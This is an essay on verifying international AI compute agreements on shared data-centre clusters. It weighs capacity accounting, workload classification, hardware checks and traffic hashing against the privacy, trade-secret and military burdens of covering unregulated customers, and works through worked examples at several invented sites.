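10^24 / (128 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.0 × 10^7 seconds

or about seven and a half months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same group about 62 years. Partitions of this size could therefore replace most other oversight under an agreement that restricted only very large runs, but not under one as strict as the MIRI draft. Methods of training over slow links would weaken them further, because several groups could then work together.

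Chips that can run models but not train them would be a better basis for exempting customers from oversight. Scher and Thiergart rate such chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. Manufacturers already sell chips meant for inference, but some of these chips can also train models without much difficulty. The new chips would have to be designed to be bad at training, and they could still run existing dangerous models.

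The claim that separation removes the need for oversight is most convincing for buildings without AI chips, but even there somebody has to make sure that none arrive. Scher and Thiergart consider a register of data centres that could be converted to AI use, perhaps starting at 1 megawatt, which is enough to power roughly 1,000 H100s. Tens of thousands of data centres might have to register. But inspectors at these sites would only need to look for AI chips and would have no reason to examine customers' data or code. A hospital or bank would therefore benefit from moving its ordinary computing out of an AI data centre.

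A closed military site might not allow even that much. If the verifier had tracked chips from the factory, it could know that 2,000 H100s had gone into the site and calculate that they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. It would need evidence from inside the site to find out whether they had done so.

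## Verifying the use of a mixed cluster

In the example cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, regulated work uses 2.16 million chip-hours a month and other customers use 5.04 million. Even if the regulated developer opened its code, data and model weights to a verifier and proved everything it had declared about them, the verifier would know nothing about the other 5.04 million chip-hours. The developer might be using some of those for a second training run under the name of an online shop. To rule that out, the verifier needs some account of what the shop's chips did, even though the shop has no duty to give one.

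Some rules avoid this problem. If an agreement only requires the developer to run a certain safety test, the developer can prove that it ran the test and the verifier can ignore the shop. If the agreement caps the number of chips a country may own, the verifier only has to count the chips, regardless of how they are used. Baker and colleagues accept that narrower rules like these need fewer checks. A ban on a kind of training is much harder to verify, because the verifier has to establish that no job on the cluster is doing that kind of training.

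### Three tasks for the verifier

Baker and colleagues start from a system in which operators declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then checks that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work complies with the rules, and that there is no undeclared work. A developer that declares a small model but trains a large one should fail the accuracy check, and one that truthfully declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences should fail the compliance check. Undeclared work can take place on known clusters or on hidden ones, which inspectors have to find by other means.

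If unregulated customers of the example cluster declared nothing, 70% of its chip-hours would be undeclared. The verifier would have to get at least a minimal declaration from them or find some other way to limit what their chips could have done.

Doing two of the tasks well does not make up for doing the third badly. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of false declarations, 90% of declared prohibited jobs, and 20% of undeclared jobs. An operator that wanted to cheat would run an undeclared job, so its risk of detection would be 20%.

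The methods that Baker and colleagues review are meant for uses of thousands of chips over several months, because sampling and approximate measurement cannot reliably distinguish small violations from error. In principle, most customers of a commercial cloud would therefore not need to be checked. But a developer could avoid being checked by dividing a large job among many small accounts. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals splitting a bank transfer to stay below the reporting limit.

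### Accounting for every chip-hour

Capacity accounting compares the computing a cluster has done with the amount its declared jobs explain. For a small customer, a billing record may be enough. With 16-bit numbers, a shop that rented 100 H100s for the whole month cannot have performed more than

100 × 720 hours × 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

whatever it did with them. Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical compute budget, and cloud providers can calculate it from data they already hold. The verifier learns the size of the rental and nothing about the shop's code or customers.

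This kind of limit is much less useful for all the unregulated customers together. At peak speed, 5.04 million chip-hours amount to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the main training run of DeepSeek-V3. The verifier therefore has to estimate how much of the capacity the declared jobs really needed, which is difficult because chips may run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their peak. One of the formulas that Baker and colleagues propose is

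Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × achievable utilisation)

Suppose the regulated developer declares a training run of 3.11 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would use all 2.16 million of its chip-hours. But if a more efficient program could reach 50%, the same run would take only 1.73 million, and the developer could use the other 430,000 for a secret run of about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50% to prevent this, an honest developer that only reaches 40% will appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a developer technical help, but a rival government may be reluctant to provide it.

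The margin for error is wider still on the unregulated side. Suppose the other customers' chips serve models at 10% of peak speed, but the operator could serve the same users at 20%. Half of the chip-hours would then be free, and a training run at 40% utilisation could use them to perform

2.52 million × 3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The verifier could rule this out only by learning enough about the customers' work to judge how many chips it needed. The verifier has the least right to question these customers, so its accounting is least exact for them.

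A dishonest operator can also overstate how much computing its declared work took. It might claim to have run the same job several times, add calculations that have no effect, or declare answers that it produced with less computing than running the full model would take. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could already estimate their customers' computing, but a verifier that suspects the provider itself can't rely on those estimates and needs its own measurements.

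### Knowing the customer and the type of job

Cloud providers hold their customers' names, payment details and network addresses, and sometimes their identity documents. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, and Heim and colleagues propose that providers examine those customers as thoroughly as banks examine high-risk clients, including finding out who ultimately owns them. On the example cluster, such checks might reveal that the regulated developer owned ten apparently unrelated shops.

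Identifying customers reveals that an honest hospital rents compute and how much, but not its patients' data. This method is also the closest to everyday use, and the American remote-access rule requires some overseas data centres to identify their customers.

Knowing who a customer is does not show what they used the chips for. Customers can also give false details, and an operator could record its own secret job under a real hospital's account. Heim and colleagues treat the provider as a check on its customers. Baker and colleagues consider the harder case in which a government has the provider, its customers and even the chip designer working together against the verifier. The verifier would then have to contact a sample of customers directly and ask whether they had used the chips.

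Workload classification estimates what type of job a customer is running. Large training runs tend to use many chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, using records from more than 3,000 jobs on a cluster at MIT. Other researchers classified different kinds of high-performance computing from power use alone.

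These results probably overstate how well classification would work on a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If 5,000 unregulated jobs ran in a month and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, the verifier would have 250 false alarms to investigate. The verifier could reduce that number by ignoring small jobs. If only 40 of the 5,000 were large enough to matter, it would expect about two false alarms.

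Classification shows what kind of work a customer is running without exposing the customer's data or code. That would be enough to enforce a ban on all large training runs in the unregulated part of the cluster, but not a rule that let customers there train some models and not others, because a permitted run and a prohibited one can look the same from outside. Baker and colleagues therefore consider classification too coarse to complete any of the three tasks by itself. Reinforcement learning makes classification harder because it alternates between training and inference within a single job.

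Heim and colleagues suggest combining classification with declarations. Customers with enough chips to raise concern would state the purpose of their work, the provider would run an automatic check, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. Some lawful customers might have to answer questions, but most customers would never hear from the verifier.

### Measuring power and traffic inside the cluster

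A verifier that does not trust the provider's records could install its own power meters, which reveal very little about a hospital's work beyond how busy its chips are.

Estimating a chip's operations from its electricity use is difficult. Baker and colleagues explain that power use depends on the chip's temperature, the format of the numbers and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Some training programs also repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires. The verifier would have to set a limit on this repetition, or an operator could claim that a secret job's operations were repeated calculations.

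The same reading may also fit several jobs. In a simplified example from the paper, one server's reading fits either 100 units of work on job A or 200 on job B, while another's fits either 200 on A or 100 on B. An operator that had done 400 units could claim the lower figure for both servers and hide half of its work. The verifier could reject such an inefficient division of jobs, but it would need a good model of how each server performs.

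A verifier could compare the pattern of power use with the pattern that a declared job produces on similar hardware, instead of counting operations. The 2026 experiments with supply current, which detected prohibited training within seconds, suggest that this might work. A dishonest operator might still find a way to run a job on fewer chips while keeping the expected pattern.

Network taps inside the cluster would provide more detail because they copy the data that servers exchange. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the verifier would have to keep only samples or analyse the data immediately. Tapping the links between individual chips would be harder because those links are about ten times faster and often proprietary. Finally, the verifier would have to prove from the recorded traffic that the cluster ran only the declared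 program, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

Taps are also far more intrusive than meters, since the samples could include patients' records. The verifier would have to analyse the samples on machines that both sides had inspected and that could release only a short result, such as whether the traffic matched the declaration. Covering the world's AI chips closely might require millions of sensors or taps, so even a working design would take time to install.

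### Rerunning declared work

The verifier can test whether a declaration is accurate by repeating part of the work. For a training run, it picks two consecutive saved versions of the model at random, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. For a model in use, it runs the declared model on a random sample of users' requests and checks whether the answers match the recorded ones.

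The developer would not want to hand over its weights for verification. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small set of machines. The verifier would supply and secure the hardware, and the developer would control what information leaves the cluster. The only output might be a pass or a fail.

A successful rerun is convincing only if the developer could not have faked the records with less compute than the work required. For example, a developer might join pieces of several training runs and present them as one. Each piece would pass a rerun, and a random sample would probably miss the few joins. The verifier could run a test that needs little compute on every saved version, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. It could also require a random order for the training data and check for memorisation of the most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences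 only to a limited extent, and a fixed random order does not suit reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own data during training.

Reruns also require computers to give the same answer twice. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of addition, and the order can vary between runs. Baker and colleagues argue that operators could make inference exactly repeatable, for instance by using whole-number arithmetic and recording which requests the chips processed together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek released software that makes the calculations of a large commercial model repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

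For unregulated customers, reruns would be the most intrusive method discussed so far. A hospital, for example, would have to let someone store its requests to a model and rerun them later. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make this less intrusive. Small customers could vouch for their own work, on the theory that a large violation would need too many of them to lie. Larger customers could keep their own logs and produce them on demand, or the operator could delete records after a few days. Cost is not a serious obstacle, since storing the data adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

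Successful reruns, however many, confirm only that the declared work took place. A prohibited training run could have used other chips at the same time, so the verifier would still need the capacity accounts.

### Checks built into the hardware

In 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud provider could not yet verify details such as a customer's training data without seeing the customer's code or data. They hoped that this would change with "confidential computing", in which hardware runs an agreed program on private data, hides the data even from the machine's owner, and signs the result.

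Baker and colleagues later worked out how such hardware could cover a whole cluster. Secure boot would ensure that each chip ran only approved basic software. That software would issue a signed certificate for every job, recording which code and data had produced which model or answers. Each chip would also keep a count of its certificates in protected storage, so the operator could not delete one without being detected. A separate test could then examine the recorded job and report only whether it complied.

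This would suit a mixed cluster well if it worked. The shop could prove, without showing anyone its code, that its job was not a prohibited training run. But its chips would have to run the approved software too, because a chip without it could do undeclared work.

The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety evaluations privately. The pilot is encouraging, but testing between willing partners is much easier than verification against a government that controls the chips. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 alone in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

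Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put the checks in a separate device next to the AI chips. Engineers could design the device for security instead of speed and add some versions to existing servers. It would monitor the data passing between chips and, in the more ambitious versions, sit inside a tamper-proof server that blocked prohibited jobs. The strongest versions would require changes to the hardware around the chips. Funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected to add $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms of all kinds in 2025, which is very little for equipment that would have to withstand attacks by a state.

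A lock can also stop computing, as well as verify how it is used. If the lock failed or someone misused it, the hospital's computing could stop along with the regulated developer's. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

While the technical methods remain unfinished, verifiers could rely more on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and many employees could report a hidden project of similar size. On a mixed cluster, the unregulated customers' staff could also help. An engineer at the shop would know that the shop had never used the 3,000 chips recorded under its name. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new equipment, but a small, loyal team might still keep its project secret.

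### Recording traffic at the data centre's edge

A data centre has far fewer links to the outside world than between its chips. Cankaya and colleagues (2026) therefore place taps only on the external links in their design, to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

Every external link would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", or several in a large facility. A good place for it is just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. The device groups the packets, hashes each group, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator and the verifier both note the time. The operator keeps the full traffic and a record of which requests and answers went into each hash.

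Later, the verifier chooses a hash and asks the operator to account for it. The operator sends the matching requests and answers to a separate, secure facility, which runs the requests again, reassembles the packets and computes a new hash. If the two hashes match, the verifier can be confident that the declared work produced the original traffic. The operator cannot later invent a more innocent record, because the hash of that record would not match the original.

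Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so the operator can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the operator has not altered them. When the device needs random numbers, each side contributes its own and commits to them before seeing the other's. The design also removes traffic details that could carry hidden messages, although some covert channels would remain, according to the paper.

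The size of each group is a compromise. If a group contained a single word of an answer, the verifier could hash every possible word and see which one matched. If it contained a month of traffic, one challenge would require the operator to repeat a month's work. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that 100 packets would be enough to prevent guessing.

Storage would be affordable. Under the paper's very pessimistic assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 chips would generate 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. In proportion, the example cluster would need about €2.25 million worth of drives.

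The unregulated customers' traffic would pass through the same device. The verifier would hold hashes of the hospital's traffic but could not read the traffic itself. But the operator would have to keep the full traffic for as long as a challenge was possible, and some cloud providers now promise certain customers that they will not keep such data.

### What 3,200 checks can find

The verifier does not need to challenge every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

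P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest record, so (1 − p)^k is the probability that all the checks do. With 3,200 checks and 0.1% of the records false,

P = 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The verifier therefore has a 96% chance of finding the misreporting. The total number of records barely affects this chance, so the method could work for a very large data centre. If only 0.01% of the records were false, the same 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 32,000 checks to get back to 96%. The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which records will be chosen and that each check reliably exposes a false one.

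Stolen model weights can make up so little of a cluster's traffic that a verifier can miss them unless it runs many checks. On the paper's assumptions, the example cluster would produce about 5 × 10^11 hashes in a month at full load, each covering roughly 20 kilobytes. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 would account for about 34 million of these hashes, or 0.0065% of the total. If the operator sent the weights out under false records, 3,200 checks would have only a 19% chance of finding one, while about 50,000 would have a 96% chance. The verifier should therefore choose the number of checks according to the smallest theft it wants to detect.

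Exempting unregulated customers would undermine the sampling. If traffic followed the same 30/70 split as chip-hours, about 2,240 of the 3,200 checks would fall on unregulated customers' records. If the verifier could challenge only regulated records, an operator could put every false record under the shop's name, and the verifier would have no chance of detecting them. The 96% figure applies only to the records the verifier can choose from.

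The formula also doesn't measure undeclared computation. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and send almost no data outside the cluster, so every record of external traffic could be accurate while the run continued. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the verifier would need other checks on how the chips are used. In an appendix, they argue that enough successful challenges would show that the operator had no time or capacity left for hidden work. This follows only if the verifier also knows how much capacity the declared work required. Most chips on the example cluster may be running at a tenth of their peak, which could leave plenty of capacity for hidden work.

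The paper presents a design and feasibility estimates but no field test. Its software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical external link carries 100 gigabits per second. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components, and according to the paper, a small team should be able to build a demonstration device in a few months. But it says the whole arrangement still needs practical validation and testing by security specialists. Guards and cameras would also have to ensure that nobody added another connection or removed a disk.

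The design focuses on language models that serve outside customers. Their computation is relatively easy to repeat. A mixed cluster might also run a weather simulation or host a hospital's image archive. The device could hash that traffic just as easily, but the verifier would need another way to confirm what produced it.

### A secret workload on a shared cluster

If a defence ministry rented 160 of the 10,000 chips and refused to say what it did with them, it could not easily hide its presence, because a verifier accounting for the whole cluster would find 160 unexplained chips. The ministry might still be able to satisfy the verifier on some points.

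The simplest thing to prove is a ceiling on the computation. Even if the chips ran at their full speed with 8-bit numbers, about twice the 16-bit rate, they could perform no more than

160 × 2 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP

in 30 days. This is below the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit a training run. The verifier would need to confirm that the ministry's chips were physically separate from the others and that the ministry did not borrow more, but it would not need to see the work.

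However, this proof would fail if the ministry saved its unfinished model and continued training it the next month, because it could then pass 10^24 FLOP after about 36 days. The verifier would have to add up the compute used across months or make sure that no saved model was carried over from one month to the next. The ceiling also cannot show compliance with the draft's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer needs approval, because the 160 chips could reach it in less than nine hours.

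Confidential computing could in principle prove more. The ministry would submit its code and data to a sealed machine, which would run an agreed test and report only a pass or a fail. The test might establish that a training run stayed below 10^22 FLOP, or that its data included no biological sequences. The verifier would also need signed certificates or reruns as evidence that the submitted job was the one the chips had run. A ministry that will not admit inspectors may also be unwilling to put classified data into a machine that the verifier helped to secure.

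As a more modest option, the ministry could let the verifier record hashes of the ministry's external traffic. The ministry would have to open the originals only in a serious dispute, and the verifier could then use the hashes to confirm that they were genuine. Until then, the hashes would show when data had left and roughly how much, but not what it was. The agreement could treat a refusal to open the originals as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest for refusals to cooperate generally, but a refusal would not prove that the ministry had run a prohibited job.

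In all these cases, the verifier still could not prove what the work was for. A small training run might produce a tool for planning fuel deliveries or one for choosing targets, and a test would distinguish them only if the negotiators had thought to check for the difference. A ceiling on training also would not show what the ministry did with existing models. The ministry's 160 chips have enough memory for ten working copies of DeepSeek-V3, and the verifier would not know which model the chips were running or what the ministry was using it for.

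## The arguments for and against covering the whole pool

A treaty could go further than current European and American law and open a whole pool to inspection because one part of it is regulated. The case for such a rule has four premises:

1. The unregulated chips can do the regulated work.
2. A verifier cannot reliably tell regulated and unregulated work apart.
3. No narrower measure gives enough assurance.
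4. The harm that coverage prevents outweighs the burden it imposes.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept coverage of the whole pool, and anyone who rejects one needs another reason to support it. What the chips can do is a technical question that engineers can settle by calculation. Telling jobs apart is also a technical question, although someone must decide how many errors are tolerable for it to count as reliable. Tests can show what a narrower measure achieves, but deciding whether that is enough takes judgement. Weighing harm against burden uses factual estimates but is mainly a value judgement.

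Coverage can mean listing chips in a register, metering their power or rerunning a customer's jobs. An argument that justifies a register may be much too weak to justify reruns.

### What the unregulated chips can do

The unregulated chips in a pool can usually do the regulated work, but small pools are the main exception. At 40% of peak speed, 48 H100s would need about 165 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and chips with slow links may be unable to train a large model at all. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing from controls for similar reasons. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would also limit the heavier duties to training runs above a high threshold, currently 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators do not slow down low-risk work. He thinks the largest runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents.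 International rules could then concentrate on the five to ten largest companies.

Small pools can be combined, however. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that a government intent on cheating could afford to split a large run among 20 sites, even if doing so cost 30% more. Each site would have 5,000 H100s and use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough if the technology develops favourably, but they expect verifiers to need much wider coverage over time. Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for his proposals.

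The two sides also differ about which models matter. If the danger comes from the most capable models of the day, small pools will matter less as the largest developers move ahead, but if it comes from any model above a fixed level of capability, better algorithms will eventually let small pools reach that level. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that governing the most capable models of the day is probably enough, because whoever has the most computing can use it to build defences. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always keep up, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Anyone who shares that doubt has a reason to cover small pools as well.

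### Whether better verification would end the need for coverage

Verifiers cannot yet reliably separate permitted from forbidden jobs on a shared cluster, but this may change. Aarne and Petrie examine flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposal to put tamper-resistant devices beside AI chips. Such a device could confirm how much computing a training run used, or which safety tests the developer ran, without revealing anything else. An operator with verifiable records of nearly every significant job in a data centre could also show that no significant forbidden job had run there.

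Those records would have to include the unregulated jobs, so a hospital on the same cluster would need the devices too. Better verification would make coverage lighter but would not remove it. Coverage might then only involve confirming that a job was not large-scale training. Aarne and Petrie's "targeted deployment" equips only some data centres, but it has to cover nearly everything in each one to support a claim that something did not happen there.

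Belfield mentions a simpler check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The check shows only whether a chip is in use, so it could confirm that chips are idle when the operator says they are. It would reveal little about a cluster in full use, because a chip serving an online shop would be just as busy as one training a forbidden model.

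### Whether a narrower measure would be enough

Separation is the most obvious alternative, but it leaves the unregulated chips as capable as before. A verifier could instead limit what those chips can do. The MIRI draft would let the coalition's technical body restrict the links between chips, their speed, or the precision of their arithmetic. Many scientific simulations need long, precise numbers, while AI training can use short ones. A chip that was fast only with long numbers would therefore suit a weather service but be poor for training. Inspectors could check the restriction without reading the weather service's data. But an online shop that wanted to run a chatbot would need different chips, and the restriction would have to withstand tampering by a government.

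Another possibility is to compare published models with declared training runs. Aarne and Petrie point out that releasing a secretly trained model would reveal that the run had taken place. Companies also have little reason to spend vast sums on a model they cannot sell. These are good reasons to leave most commercial customers alone, but they do not apply to a government that wants a model for its own use. Aarne and Petrie accept that under targeted verification, governments could secretly continue an AI race in data centres without the devices.

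The premise that only covering the whole pool gives enough assurance is much stronger for a treaty between rivals than for a domestic law. A regulator overseeing domestic companies can often rely on search powers, employees who report violations, and the companies' wish to stay within the law. Rival governments have much less to rely on. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

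### Weighing the harm against the burden

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify their agreement. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

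The whole risk is the wrong figure to set against the burden on a hospital, however. What matters is how much of the risk disappears when the verifier also covers unregulated work:

Reduction in risk = p × q × d

Coverage would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by p × q × d, where p is the chance of a catastrophe without coverage, q is the chance that such a catastrophe would come from unregulated work on a known cluster, and d is the chance that coverage would stop it. If p is 10%, and we assume for illustration that q is 5% and d is 50%, the reduction is 0.25 percentage points. That is worth a great deal of inconvenience if the catastrophe is the death of everyone, but it may not be if the catastrophe is a cyberattack costing a few billion dollars.

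The value of q is especially uncertain. A government planning to cheat might prefer a hidden site, which would make q small. But it might prefer one because inspectors cover the known sites, and q would then rise if those inspections stopped.

Extinction is also such a large harm that this calculation could justify almost any monitoring, including the monitoring of home computers, which Scher and colleagues reject. They evidently accept that some burdens are too great even when they reduce the risk, so the size of the harm is not enough by itself to justify covering the whole pool.

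### Privacy, trade secrets and research

The burden on privacy depends mainly on the method. Scher and Thiergart describe reruns of customers' jobs as potentially quite invasive and security cameras as much less so. The MIRI draft would allow both. It notes that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site. Those inspectors watch the regulated business's own work, but an inspector at a shared data centre might see the records of patients who have no connection with the regulated developer.

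Trade secrets are a particular problem for developers, who would have to disclose their code and data before a run above 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft requires supervision and access logs, and forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data, but an expert could still remember a clever training method. The draft also limits runs of that size to techniques from an approved list, which leaves developers with fewer new methods to protect. They would have much more to lose under a milder agreement that let companies keep competing on methods.

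Inspection, such as a meter on a computer science department's cluster, would harm academic research far less than the draft's ban on research into better general-purpose training methods. Small training runs need no approval, and the coalition could make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

A government could also abuse the monitoring to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse but expect worse without an agreement, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't will compare life under the monitoring with life today and find it much worse.

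### Military computing

A defence ministry has to worry about what a rival could learn from an inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that a rule covering, for example, all data centres above 5 megawatts could include the government's classified networks. They estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so they would rather track AI chips than buildings. Tracking chips would exclude systems such as a ministry's payroll but would still cover its AI.

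The EU's AI Act and the comprehensive nuclear agreements make exceptions for military activity, but neither deals with chips that civilian and military users share.

The MIRI draft covers military clusters, but Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. According to the notes to the draft, armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and treating sites differently could make the agreement look unfair. If the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let the coalition verify that they stay off. This requirement might well lead an army that depends on those chips to advise its government against signing.

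Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement that a ministry might accept more easily, in which a military data centre has no connection to outside networks and releases only short, verifiable statements of compliance, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Rival governments would both have to trust the device that produced the statements, and nobody has yet built one that they trust. Exempting military sites completely would be simpler, but it would allow a government to do forbidden training in any building it called military. If dangerous training is banned, lighter inspection is therefore easier to justify than no inspection.

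### The incentive to avoid safeguarded chips

Coverage can also discourage owners from accepting safeguarded chips in the first place. Suppose that a company has U unsafeguarded chips and can buy S more on condition that it accepts inspection. Let v be the yearly value to the company of each new chip after paying for it, and c the yearly cost of having a chip inspected, including the risk to secrets. If inspection applies only to the new chips, the company gains by buying them when v is greater than c. If the new chips expose the whole cluster, it gains only when

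S × v > (S + U) × c, or v / c > 1 + U / S

If a company with 7,000 chips wants 3,000 more, each new chip must be worth at least 3.3 times the cost of inspecting one, while for a company with 97,000 chips that wants the same number, each must be worth at least 33 times that cost. The rule therefore most discourages the largest owners, whom a verifier most wants to reach.

Many owners would accept the new safeguarded chips but put them in another building. They could then do routine work on those chips and keep their most advanced models on the others. The verifier would receive accurate records from the safeguarded site but learn nothing about the most important work.

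The evidence that AI developers would behave this way is indirect because no international agreement in force contains such a rule. Aarne and Petrie report that after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around them. The smuggling shows that buyers will evade a rule that denies them chips, but they might still accept chips that came with inspections. Aarne and Petrie also expect anyone willing to break the rules openly to move the work to chips without the devices, which is reasonable but only a prediction.

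India's decision in 2006 to leave facilities inside strategic hubs off its civilian nuclear list is a somewhat closer comparison. It shows a government protecting its sensitive facilities from inspection, but not how much useful equipment a company would give up to avoid inspection.

A rule can reduce this incentive by making refusal less useful. Belfield would allow imports of advanced chips only into countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified. A company could not escape that condition by keeping its new chips in a separate building, because the condition applies to the country. The MIRI draft goes further: it would cover every large cluster in member countries, whatever chips the cluster contained, and would normally deny chips to countries outside the agreement. An owner would gain nothing by refusing a particular chip, but a government could still hide chips or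 refuse to join. Countries that can make their own chips would have the most freedom to do either.

As a milder remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest registering powerful chips that lack the verification devices and inspecting a random selection of them. Owners who avoided the devices would still be on the register, and inspectors could check that they were not assembling large undeclared clusters. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips because they expect the administrative cost and harm to trade to outweigh the benefit. For data-centre chips, registration looks like a sensible first step because it places little burden on owners and exposes none of their work.

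### Three cases

The following sites are invented. The table shows how long their unregulated or military chips would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training, and 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's proposals. It assumes the chips are H100s running at 40% of peak speed, with links good enough for them to work together.

| Site | All chips | Unregulated or military chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
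|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 64 | 48 | 20 months | 165 years |
| Hyperscale cloud | 100,000 | 70,000 | 10 hours | 41 days |
| Joint civilian and military site | 40,000 | 20,000 | 35 hours | 145 days |

At the university, one regulated project uses 16 chips and other researchers share the remaining 48. Whether inspectors should cover the whole cluster depends on what those 48 chips could do. If an agreement covers only runs above 10^26 FLOP, they could not do the regulated work in any realistic time, so inspectors should look only at the project. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP is conceivable, but it would take up most of the cluster for 20 months, and colleagues would probably notice. The MIRI draft also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which the 48 chips could reach in six days. That is a real argument for covering the whole cluster under that draft, though a register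 and a power meter would be a more proportionate start than rerunning everyone's research.

On the hyperscale cloud, a very large shared facility, a regulated developer rents 30,000 chips. The other 70,000 could do the same work, so the case for covering the whole pool depends on whether a narrower measure is enough. Suppose no other customer rents more than 100 chips. To perform 10^26 FLOP, a cheat would have to control half of the unregulated chips, which means at least 350 accounts, for nearly three months. Checks on customers' identities and the traffic between their accounts should have a good chance of finding an operation of that size, provided the verifier can trust the provider's records. The verifier could then leave most customers alone.

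A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about ten such accounts for a month, and their activity could easily look like ordinary business use. To enforce a limit that low, the verifier would have to meter every chip in the cloud. It could still inspect more closely only those groups of chips that appeared to be training one model, without opening the hospital's files.

At the joint site, the defence ministry uses half of the chips and refuses to describe its work. Those chips could complete a forbidden run under either limit, and a verifier with no access to them could not tell whether they had. Separating the two halves would protect the civilian customers from unnecessary inspection but would not reveal what the ministry was doing. A verifier might be able to use a ceiling on total computation to clear a ministry with 160 chips, but not one with 20,000.

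The decision at the joint site therefore depends on whether preventing the harm is worth the burden on national defence. The host government will give more weight to its military secrets, and its rival to the 35 hours. If the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, the military half should be inspected in some form, preferably one that releases only statements of compliance. If the agreement addresses a smaller danger, an exemption may be a reasonable concession to get the host to sign. In either case, the civilian customers should have their own network and power meters, so that inspectors can clear their chips even if the ministry's have to be switched off.
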